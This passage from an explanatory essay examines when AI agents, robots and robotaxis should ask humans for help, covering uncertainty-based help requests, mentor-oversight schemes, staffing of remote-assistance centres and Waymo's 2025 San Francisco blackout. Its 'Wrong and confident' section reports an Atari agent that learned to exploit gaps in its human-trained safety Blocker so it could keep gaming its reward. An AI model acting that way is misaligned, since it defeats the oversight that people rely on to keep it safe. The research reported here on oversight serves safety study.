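These results are dated because they come from 2023 language models. In simulated tests with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closer overall to its 85 per cent target than the alternatives, which included asking the LLM directly whether it was certain. Ren and colleagues also had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target of 75 per cent. The robot completed 74 per cent of 50 trials and asked for help at 58 per cent of the steps. A simpler method that added up the LLM's probabilities had about the same success rate but asked for help at 72 per cent of the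 steps. Without help, the robot completed 38 per cent of the trials.

In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo planned correctly in 87 per cent of scenarios but completed only 76 per cent, below the target of 85 per cent. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that physical actions succeed, and some of them failed. The robot asked for help in 67 per cent of scenarios. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the robot still planned correctly in 87 per cent of scenarios but asked for help in 86 per cent.

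These robots asked for help in most of their scenarios, which would be unworkable for a large fleet. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all cases, including those where the robot asks, so the robot may be wrong more often when it acts alone. In the kitchen, 13 in 100 plans were wrong and the robot acted without asking in 33. If all the wrong plans were among those 33, it was wrong nearly 40 per cent of the time when it acted alone. The true share was probably lower, but the guarantee does not rule out the higher figure. It also counts a misplaced apple and a metal bowl in a microwave as equal errors, because it does not include the harm L. Developers have to account for harm themselves by choosing a stricter target for dangerous tasks.

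### What an agent that asks can guarantee

A vehicle in a new city, or on a street where roadworks began this morning, may face a different distribution of situations from the one its examples came from. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that starts with no examples and learns as it goes, in a setting where a single mistake may be irreparable, which rules out learning by trial and error.

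At each step, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding it for the whole run. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the answers of the mentor, who may be imperfect. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent by its regret, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe in 99 per cent of runs and the agent in 96 per cent, the regret is 0.03.

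The agent needs some way to reuse the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as the action the mentor would choose there. The difference in safety is at most a constant K times the distance between the two situations.

They proved that safety is impossible in general, even with this assumption. If an agent's rate of asking falls towards zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

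To see why, imagine a line of possible situations from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own right action, which reveals nothing about the others. Let K be 1, so that a wrong action carries on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times can learn the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, and about half of its guesses will be wrong, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. (These numbers are invented, but the construction follows the proof.)

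The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this family has limited complexity by one of two standard measures, the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension. If the VC dimension is used, they also require that situations do not concentrate too heavily in any small region.

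Their algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor. Before taking the action a candidate recommends, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each one from being too dangerous. The algorithm also occasionally asks at random, even in familiar situations.

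With these assumptions, the regret (the total extra risk over the run) and the rate of requests both approach zero as the planned length of the run increases. A longer run therefore ends with less total extra risk than a short one, provided that the designers tune the algorithm to the length of the run.

A machine must do its job as well as avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that collect rewards in a world where some actions cannot be undone. For example, an agent may face two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot tell which is which without help or further assumptions. They proved that with a mentor, the agent's average reward per step approaches what the mentor would have earned, and its rate of requests again approaches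 zero.

The request rate may fall very slowly, though. In the 2025 result, the bound on the rate shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. A real system might do better than this worst-case bound, but a street scene has many more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could improve the bound considerably.

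They also acknowledge that the algorithm needs to measure the distance between situations perfectly, and nobody can yet build a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The proof also assumes that the mentor's answer always arrives before the agent has to act, so d is zero in the ask-or-act rule, but a taxi or spacecraft has no such guarantee.

### When help is scarce

The idea that a system should weigh the drawbacks of asking before it makes a request goes back at least to Horvitz in 1999. Scerri and colleagues added uncertain human response times in 2002. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to several AI agents that do office work for one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the person. The paper assigns separate penalties to interrupting the person, to the time the person spends answering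 and to each period of delay.

They found that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works. Waiting delays such an agent little, so its d is low. A taxi stuck behind cones usually has no other work, so waiting delays it more.

An agent can also keep looking before it asks. Suppose the records have an even chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10 per cent chance. Eventually, asking becomes the better choice. If the agent finds the answer after asking, it can withdraw the question, much as Waymo's ADS often resolves a request before anyone replies.

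They also proved that no rule is optimal if it ranks questions by looking at each task separately, because answering one question delays all the others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cost 18 to 31 per cent less on average than three common rules for deciding when to ask.

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies when an AI agent with a fixed budget of help should ask for it during simulated household tasks. The helper was a stronger AI model or a search procedure, so the experiments tested the timing of requests but did not include human delays or mistakes.

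Min and colleagues first tried asking whenever the estimated chance of success fell below a threshold. This worked for deciding whether to abandon a task, but not for deciding when to get help with a single step. The helper would improve the situation, the weaker agent would take over and get into trouble again, and another request would follow. They then trained the agent to ask only when

extra chance of success > r × extra use of help

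The system asks for help only if doing so raises its chance of success by at least r for each extra request it expects to make, including any later requests that the choice leads to. If r is 0.1, a single request has to raise the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers adjust r until the expected number of requests fits the budget.

On the harder of two types of task, the agent succeeded 30 per cent of the time alone and 67.5 per cent of the time with help at every step, or 7.8 times per task. The priced rule reached 62.5 per cent with about one request per task. The threshold reached 42.5 per cent with 1.8 requests, which was worse than asking at random steps (50 per cent with 2.9 requests). There were only 40 test tasks, so the gap between the priced rule and constant help is two tasks. Still, the threshold's poor result is a useful warning, because "ask when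 uncertain" is an obvious design.

In the ask-or-act rule, r replaces c + d, and its value is set by the budget rather than by anyone's wage. Similarly, for a fleet with a busy assistance centre, c should include the harm from making other vehicles wait longer.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose an agent that gives up control when its prospects look poor. It receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for an enormous penalty. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. When the value it predicts for its best plan drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

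If the penalty is 999, the agent yields whenever it estimates at least a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving that penalty from then on. Designers can make the agent more cautious by increasing the penalty, which amounts to raising L for everything unfamiliar. The agent also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn from the mentors.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, while the share of time it spends under mentor control shrinks toward zero. They also proved that, if the penalty is large enough, the agent will not cause any event that a short computer program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. The scheme's safety therefore depends on the mentors, and the agent would avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined.

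### The cost of teaching a machine what is dangerous

All these mentors are theoretical and answer as often as needed. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used real people and counted the hours they spent supervising. Its AI agents learned to play Atari video games while a person watched every frame and blocked actions that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. After about four hours, the researchers trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the supervision.

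In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the Blocker reduced deaths to a fiftieth of the unsupervised rate.

The human hours required equal the time to judge one observation, times the number of observations per catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes needed as examples for the Blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The number of observations per catastrophe was low only because the untrained agent kept attempting the forbidden action. After it learned to avoid that action, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that had already learned this would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

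They estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall off, and concluded that the scheme as built would not scale to more complicated environments. Like the well-trained Pong agent, a competent ADS makes dangerous mistakes so rarely that collecting examples by watching it would take an enormous amount of labour.

One remedy Saunders and colleagues proposed is on-demand assistance, in which the person takes a break while the agent is in familiar territory and is called back when it approaches something new. Their condition is that the algorithm that decides when to call must catch every new kind of catastrophe, either by blocking the action itself or by making sure that a person is watching.

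### Wrong and confident

Uber's test car in Tempe did not meet that condition. For most of the time the ADS tracked the woman, its estimate of p was in effect close to zero, so no reasonable values of c and d would have made it ask.

Comparing several answers does not always expose such an error. Ren and colleagues tested a method that put each question to the LLM 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. In some scenarios, the LLM never chose the right option, so the method gave that option a probability of zero, and asking for help more often overall did not change that.

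KnowNo allows for confident mistakes, because those among its 400 examples loosen the cut-off. But a target of 85 per cent still permits errors in up to 15 per cent of cases, and these can include confident mistakes that trigger no request for help. Developers could set a stricter target, but above 99.75 per cent, 400 examples are too few to rule out any option, so the robot asks every time. A target of one failure in a million would need about a million labelled examples.

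A machine that keeps learning can learn to exploit gaps in its safeguard. In Road Runner, the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker presumably missed the danger because the position looked so different from its examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate to a twentieth.

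People outside the vehicle can sometimes ask for help instead. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents with automated vehicles, many of which required first responders to get remote help or disable the self-driving system. But responders can do this only once the vehicle is visibly in trouble, and usually only if it has stopped. A fixed rule that requests help when the vehicle is standing still has the same limitation.

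Plaut's agent and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent both make some requests for help at random, whether or not the software is uncertain. Random requests can reveal a fault but are unlikely to prevent a particular accident. Suppose that a fleet makes a million decisions a day, that one in 10,000 is a confident error, and that the software sends one decision in 1,000 to a person at random. The fleet then makes 100 confident errors a day, and a person sees about one every ten days. Engineers could use that one to correct the fault in every vehicle, but by then the fleet would have made the same kind of error about a thousand times.

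## How many people a fleet needs

Each request for help takes up an assistant's time, whether or not the vehicle needed to ask. If a company has too few assistants, vehicles sit in the road waiting for answers. If it has too many, it loses some of the savings from on-demand assistance by paying people to wait for requests. Telephone companies had the same problem with their switchboards, and in 1917 the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published formulas that call centres still use to plan shifts.

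### Arrivals, handling time and the wait

The calculation starts from the arrival rate (requests per hour), the average handling time and the number of assistants on duty, n. Multiplying the arrival rate by the handling time gives the offered load, a, the average number of assistants the requests would keep busy. Dividing a by n gives utilisation, the share of an assistant's working time spent on requests.

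Suppose ten assistants receive 900 requests an hour in total, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. That is 27,000 seconds, or 7.5 hours, of work arriving every hour. The offered load is therefore 7.5, and with ten assistants, utilisation is 75 per cent.

If the requests came exactly four seconds apart and each took exactly 30 seconds, no vehicle would ever wait. But requests bunch together by chance, and some take much longer than others. Erlang's waiting formula, known as Erlang C, gives the chance that a new request finds every assistant busy:

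P(wait) = B / (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(n−1)/(n−1)!

B = (a^n / n!) × n / (n − a)

Each term in A stands for the time the centre spends with a particular number of requests in hand, from none up to n − 1, when at least one assistant is free. B covers all the time when everyone is busy. In the example, A is about 1,404 and B about 621, so 31 per cent of requests have to wait. The average wait across all requests is

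P(wait) × handling time / (n − a) = 0.307 × 30 / 2.5 = 3.7 seconds

Most requests don't wait at all, and those that do wait 12 seconds on average.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most are short and a few are long, and that every request waits until someone answers it. The last assumption doesn't always hold for Waymo's cars, which often solve the problem themselves before anyone answers and so shorten the queue.

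With the same ten assistants, waits grow slowly at first and then very fast:

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Share that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 75% | 31% | 3.7 seconds |
| 1,080 | 90% | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 1,140 | 95% | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 1,188 | 99% | 96% | Nearly 5 minutes |

Between the first row and the last, requests rise by about a third and the average wait becomes almost 80 times as long. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) calls this steep rise in waits near full capacity a central insight of research on staffing. Assistants being idle for a quarter of their shift therefore doesn't show that the centre has too many of them.

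Above 1,200 requests an hour, ten assistants cannot keep up and the formula no longer applies. At 1,350 an hour, the backlog grows by 150 an hour. After one hour, a new request waits behind 150 others for about 7.5 minutes. If requests then fall back to 900 an hour, the assistants can work through the backlog at only 300 an hour, so clearing it takes another half hour.

### Large centres and their margins

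With seventy assistants at the same 75 per cent utilisation, only about 1.4 per cent of requests would have to wait, compared with 31 per cent with ten. In a large centre, a burst of requests from one group of vehicles usually coincides with a lull elsewhere.

A company can use this advantage to save on staff. The usual guide is the square-root rule, which *Liability Sharing and Staffing* traces to Halfin and Whitt in 1981:

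n = a + β√a

The company chooses the number β according to how much spare capacity it wants. The ten-person centre has a β of about 0.9. If its requests increase tenfold, the load is 75, and the rule gives about 83 assistants. In that case, 27 per cent of requests would wait, slightly fewer than before, even though the company would have hired 17 fewer people than if it had multiplied its staff by ten.

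The saving in staff makes the centre more fragile. Ten assistants with a load of 7.5 can absorb a 33 per cent increase in requests before the backlog grows without limit, but 83 assistants with a load of 75 can absorb only 11 per cent. This smaller margin is safe enough when requests are independent, because random variation is proportionally smaller in a large fleet, but not when a single event makes many vehicles request help at once.

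Software can also change the order in which assistants answer. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes a system that uses short messages from the vehicles to identify those likely to need an operator's attention. Helping a car in a junction before one in a parking bay is sensible, but if both requests take equally long to answer, the average wait stays the same because the car in the parking bay waits longer.

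### What the companies' figures imply

Applying any of this to a real fleet requires knowing how often its vehicles request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose this. Waymo certainly has the figures. In its letter, the company describes tracking requests by city and time of day and using projected trips and mileage to plan staffing. It also says that requests per mile have fallen "materially", but withholds the numbers as trade secrets.

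Waymo's published figures allow a rough upper limit on how often its agents could answer vehicles. According to Waymo, its vehicles drove over four million miles a week in February 2026, or about 23,800 miles an hour averaged over day and night. With about 70 agents on duty, that is roughly 340 miles of driving per agent-hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, an agent working nonstop could give 120 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven.

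This ceiling is inferred rather than measured. The true number of answers must be lower, because a centre running at full utilisation would have an endless queue and some of the 70 agents belong to the Event Response Team, which also deals with collisions and towing. The ceiling depends heavily on the assumed 30 seconds per answer. It would be about one answer per mile if answers took 10 seconds, and one per 11 miles if they took two minutes. If the fleet drove twice its average mileage in the busiest hour and the number of agents stayed at 70, the 30-second ceiling for that hour would be one answer per 5.7 miles. The vehicles may send more requests than agents can answer, because they resolve most of them before an agent replies.

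By Waymo's figure, 70 agents are on duty at one time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives 70 as the number of people Waymo employs in the role, but filling 70 posts around the clock would take about 300, at 4.2 people per post and before allowing for leave and sickness. Giving each vehicle its own supervisor around the clock would take 12,600.

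Seventy people cannot drive 3,000 cars, so this ratio rules out remote driving. Human Progress argues that it also shows the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input. But the cars could still request help quite often at this ratio, as a comparison with Cruise shows.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023. Hickert and colleagues cite press reports that its cars triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise itself said every 4 to 5 miles. The company told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The New York Times put Cruise's operations staff at 1.5 workers per car, but that figure includes many employees who weren't remote assistants.

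If Cruise's cars averaged 10 mph and each session took 30 seconds, 15 to 20 cars would have produced 30 to 50 requests an hour and kept an assistant busy for 25 to 42 per cent of the time. That fits another figure Hickert and colleagues quote, that assistants answered 98 per cent of sessions within three seconds.

If Waymo's cars in 2026 asked for help as often as Cruise's did in 2023, once every 4.5 miles, they would send about 5,300 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, those requests would keep 44 people fully occupied, so 70 agents would be busy 63 per cent of the time and could answer nearly every request immediately. Waymo's cars probably ask less often, given the progress the company describes, but the staffing ratio doesn't show this, because much of the difference between 15 and 43 cars per assistant could come from running a larger pool at higher utilisation.

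The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026) describes a robot delivery service that Woowa Brothers, a South Korean food delivery company, runs in Seoul's Gangnam district. The service started in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20, which operate 14 hours a day. At first, one remote operator could oversee two or three robots, but one can now oversee more than 20, about the whole fleet.

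The company attributes the improvement to a change from dedicated supervision to on-demand assistance. The robots also improved, and remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level, roughly in proportion to the increase in robots per operator. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, but they probably depended on each other, because an operator can handle 20 robots only if they rarely need help and don't have to be watched constantly.

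The 99.2 per cent is a share of distance. The robots travel more than 7,000 kilometres a month, so they cover about 56 kilometres with human help. Human help could account for a considerably larger share of their time, because a robot stuck against a kerb covers no distance while an operator works out how to free it. Staffing depends on that time, but the company did not publish the number or length of the interventions.

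*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long robots needed human help, though these were laboratory robots learning to handle objects. In the least demanding of four tasks, a robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of operation. In the most demanding, it needed 42 seconds in 1,365. At those rates, one operator shared by ten robots would be busy for an estimated 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time.

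The paper notes that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. With a single operator, Erlang's formula gives a probability of waiting equal to the share of time the operator is busy. An operator who is busy 30 per cent of the time will therefore keep roughly 30 per cent of requests waiting, or slightly fewer in a group of only ten robots. A robot in a laboratory can pause until the operator is free. Requests to Woowa's single operator in Seoul would overlap in the same way, but the waiting robots would be stopped on a public pavement.

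### Supervising motorway merges

Some vehicles cannot wait even a few seconds. In the two studies by Hickert, Wu and colleagues, a person takes over an automated vehicle when it might collide with another while joining a motorway. If no supervisor is free, the merge happens without one. The studies therefore use Erlang's other formula, Erlang B, which gives the share of requests that find everyone busy and are lost:

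P(unsupervised) = (a^n / n!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^n/n!)

The 2021 study by Hickert and colleagues was mostly mathematical. It used a ring road with slip roads to represent a long motorway, and compared automated vehicles that could not communicate with each other, vehicles that shared their planned movements, and vehicles that also made room for one another. Sharing plans helps because a supervisor no longer has to allow for everything the other vehicle might do. The study found that making room reduced the need for supervision by orders of magnitude, and that each supervisor could then cover more vehicles as automated vehicles became a larger share of traffic.

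The 2024 study tested this on reconstructed traffic from three Californian counties. The researchers ran a full day with automated vehicles making up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of traffic, and recorded the largest number of supervisors needed at any moment. They used a warning time of five seconds, citing a review of 129 studies of people taking over from automation, in which more than 80 per cent of the average takeover times were below five seconds.

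With automated vehicles at 75 per cent of traffic, the simulated counties needed these numbers:

| County | One supervisor per vehicle | Every merge | Risky merges, no communication | Risky merges, vehicles make room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 15,329 | 82 | 67 | 38 |
| Orange | 10,025 | 101 | 59 | 37 |
| San Bernardino | 10,171 | 111 | 49 | 30 |

Almost all of the reduction comes from the first step, supervising only merges. In Los Angeles, this cuts the number of people needed by 99.5 per cent. Picking out the risky merges and having vehicles cooperate halves the number that remains.

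Cooperating vehicles made room by moving to the next lane when there was space, which lowered average traffic speed by about 3 per cent at worst. The study also supports the earlier result about growing fleets. In Los Angeles, with cooperating vehicles, one supervisor covered about 200 automated vehicles when they were a quarter of traffic and about 400 when they were three quarters. Some of this increase comes from fleet size alone, since coverage rose from about 160 to about 230 even without any communication between vehicles.

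These are peak requirements, and the average was far lower. The 38 supervisors in Los Angeles would have had 12 merges to supervise at a typical moment. Hickert and colleagues suggest that this spare capacity could make the job easier, but they left breaks and the time between tasks to later research.

They also found that one team for all three counties needs fewer people than three separate teams, and that the saving grows as the required reliability rises. Their formula can illustrate this with the day's average workloads, taking the case in which a quarter of vehicles are automated and cooperate. To leave no more than one risky merge in a hundred unsupervised, separate teams would need 12 people in Orange County, 11 in San Bernardino and 14 in Los Angeles, 37 in all. A single team would need 27. For one in a million, the separate teams would need 63 people and the single team 41. (The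 real requirement would be higher, because a company has to staff for the busiest hour and not for the average one.)

A combined team works well if the counties are busy at different times. The simulated day was ordinary, yet it included a sharp afternoon peak in Los Angeles. A storm, a large public event or a failure of the vehicles' shared software could make all three counties busy at once, and the company would then need the 22 people it had saved by combining the teams.

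### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay at home.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can do this without help, but sometimes they send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

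Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but for several hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to their depots, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above usual, and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm and started parking its cars or calling them back. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

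Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet recorded 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo vehicles entered the area during those hours, so each stopped about twice on average. KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both mistakenly describe the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo noted that some stoppages had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams, so dark traffic lights caused fewer than 1,593, but the company did not estimate how many. Over 96 per cent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself.

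The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo presents this as evidence that its software can cope with a blackout, and it probably is for a single car. The trouble arose because so many cars requested confirmation at the same time.

In the ten-assistant example, if the 900 requests an hour were independent, the hourly count would typically vary by about 30 (the square root of 900). A jump to 1,350 would be 15 times that variation and would essentially never happen by chance. But a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once for the same reason. If a company uses Erlang's formula with data from normal days, even years of them, the resulting staffing level won't account for such a surge.

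The total work may not have been very large. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a 30-second request, the requests would have added 58 hours of work, which 70 agents with nothing else to do could finish in 50 minutes. Waymo has not published how many agents were free that evening, how many requests they received or how long each took. Most of those on duty would already have been helping cars in other cities. If a quarter of them were free and all 829 cars had asked at once, clearing the queue at 30 seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. By then the first cars answered would have reached other dark junctions and might have asked again. Each request probably also took longer than usual, because the agent had to judge a crowded junction with no signals and sometimes with police directing traffic.

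The event overloaded other queues as well. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law due to take effect in July 2026 would require an answer within 30 seconds. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the mayor had to contact Waymo's executives directly. Passengers also had trouble getting through. Transport Topics describes a rider in a stationary car who tried customer support for about three minutes, gave up and walked.

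According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve 62 or 63 cars, depending on the account. The head of the city's emergency department complained that its responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, and SFCTA reports at least two.

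Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a hearing on 9 January at which a Waymo representative declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the disruption an "operational management failure". The timeline supports this. Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic lights going dark and the surge, and then took almost another hour to suspend the service. It told the city's supervisors that it had not stopped immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

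But the software was partly at fault. On 20 December the cost of asking, c in the ask-or-act rule, rose for every car at once, and the cars kept asking under a policy set when the fleet was much smaller. Hundreds of cars using the same check together made traffic worse, though the check was sensible for one car at one broken traffic light.

### Preparing for the next surge

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there cross dark junctions with fewer confirmation checks. Staff also get an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. SFCTA adds that Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems.

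The company also told the supervisors that it had improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added, or when it would have enough capacity to ensure better response times. One supervisor asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo's director of product management replied that the agents' location had made no difference. This is plausible, because the median signal delay from its overseas centres is a quarter of a second, while the cars waited minutes because no agent was free.

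Hiring extra staff for a surge that may come once in several years is expensive. To handle 50% more requests, the ten-person centre would need at least two more people on every shift, or around eight more employees, just to stop the backlog growing, and more than that to keep waits short. People on standby at home cost less, but they need time to log in and understand the situation, and in San Francisco the service went from a normal queue to a suspension in 55 minutes.

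A company can also take vehicles off the road before the queue gets too long. According to its letter, Zoox monitors in real time how busy its assistants are across all its centres. If they are too busy, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more assistants or moves sessions to another centre. Reducing the fleet loses fares, but it works whatever caused the surge in requests. The company has to start early, though, because cars already carrying passengers keep sending requests until they finish their trips.

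Waymo's new alert for dark traffic signals would help less in an earthquake that left the signals on but covered the streets in debris. Cars would then request help with blocked lanes, possibly in several cities around the bay at once. An alert based on the total number of waiting requests would work in both cases, and Waymo could set it to go off well before the wait reached two minutes.

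## What the vehicle does while it waits

A vehicle that asks for help has to wait while its request reaches the assistance centre, an assistant becomes free, that person reads the scene and decides, and the answer travels back. Its response time is the sum of these:

response time = latency out + queue + reading and deciding + latency back

Latency is only the time the signal spends travelling. In the example of ten assistants at 75 per cent utilisation, a request averaged 3.7 seconds in the queue and 30 seconds with an assistant. If the signal takes 0.15 seconds each way, the response time is 34 seconds, and latency makes up less than 1 per cent of it. Waymo's agents must usually be quicker, since Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the average response time is "a matter of seconds". The same latency would be only 6 per cent of a five-second response.

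### Latency in milliseconds and metres

Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latencies. Aurora and Tesla gave neither. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way figures for the other five, some of which it got only by asking again:

| Company | Usual latency, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
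| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

Signals take almost four times as long to travel from a Motional vehicle to the agent as they do to return, probably because the vehicle has to compress and send video, while the agent sends back a short instruction.

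Markey's office objected that Waymo's latency from the Philippines is two-thirds higher than from its US centres. Waymo had argued that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, noting that its US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Distance does matter across the Pacific, because light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second and so takes at least 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to Manila. That is over half of the extra 100 milliseconds. But Waymo has the stronger argument on safety, at least for advice, because using an overseas agent adds a fifth of a second to the round trip, which is less than an agent adds by looking at the picture a second time.

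Waymo published only median signal times, which is a weakness because half of all signals take longer and the median doesn't show how much longer. May Mobility's worst case is roughly four times its usual figure.

At 65 mph a vehicle travels 29 metres a second. The table shows how far it goes during various delays at that speed, at a typical city speed and at a crawl:

| Delay | At 2 mph | At 25 mph | At 65 mph |
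|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 0.1 m | 1.7 m | 4.4 m |
| 300 ms | 0.3 m | 3.4 m | 9 m |
| 500 ms | 0.4 m | 5.6 m | 15 m |
| 10 seconds | 9 m | 112 m | 290 m |

On a freeway, a vehicle travels about two car lengths in 300 milliseconds. It travels nearly the length of three football pitches in ten seconds, which would be a quick answer from a person who has never seen the street.

### Late steering and late advice

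Even the two car lengths are a problem for a remote driver. Suppose a car starts to drift right and the latency is 150 milliseconds each way. The driver sees the drift 150 milliseconds late, and the correction takes another 150 milliseconds to reach the wheels. The driver sees no effect for 300 milliseconds after turning the wheel and may well turn it further. By the time the picture shows the car coming back, it has turned too far, and the driver has to correct in the other direction with the same delay.

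Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. In that research, a 2019 experiment by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, 28 people drove through several scenarios in a simulator with varying latency, and their performance was already worse at about 300 milliseconds. A small simulator study cannot show how many crashes that would cause on a real road, and a driver creeping out of a parking bay has much more margin than one on a freeway. Still, if 300 milliseconds is the delay around the whole loop, from event to picture to correction, Waymo's US centres would be at that level and its overseas centres, at 500 milliseconds, well above it. Waymo has never used remote driving and gives sensitivity to latency as the reason. Tesla does use it, but caps the speed at 10 mph, at which a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

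Advice goes out of date more slowly. "Use the left lane past the cones" is usually still good ten seconds after the agent gives it. The ADS also checks the advice against its own sensors before acting on it. Zoox cites this check in its letter, arguing that its robotaxi would not follow guidance based on an old picture if it conflicted with what is now in the road. May Mobility adds a simpler precaution by having its system reject expired commands.

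The check is weaker when the agent supplies a fact that the ADS could not establish itself, because the ADS has little to compare the answer with. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The office suggested that a slow connection might have given the agent an outdated view, but offered no evidence. A quarter-second delay would have mattered only if the bus driver had extended the sign at almost exactly that moment, so an ordinary human mistake seems more likely. The office also notes that nobody has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

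### Stopping, and where

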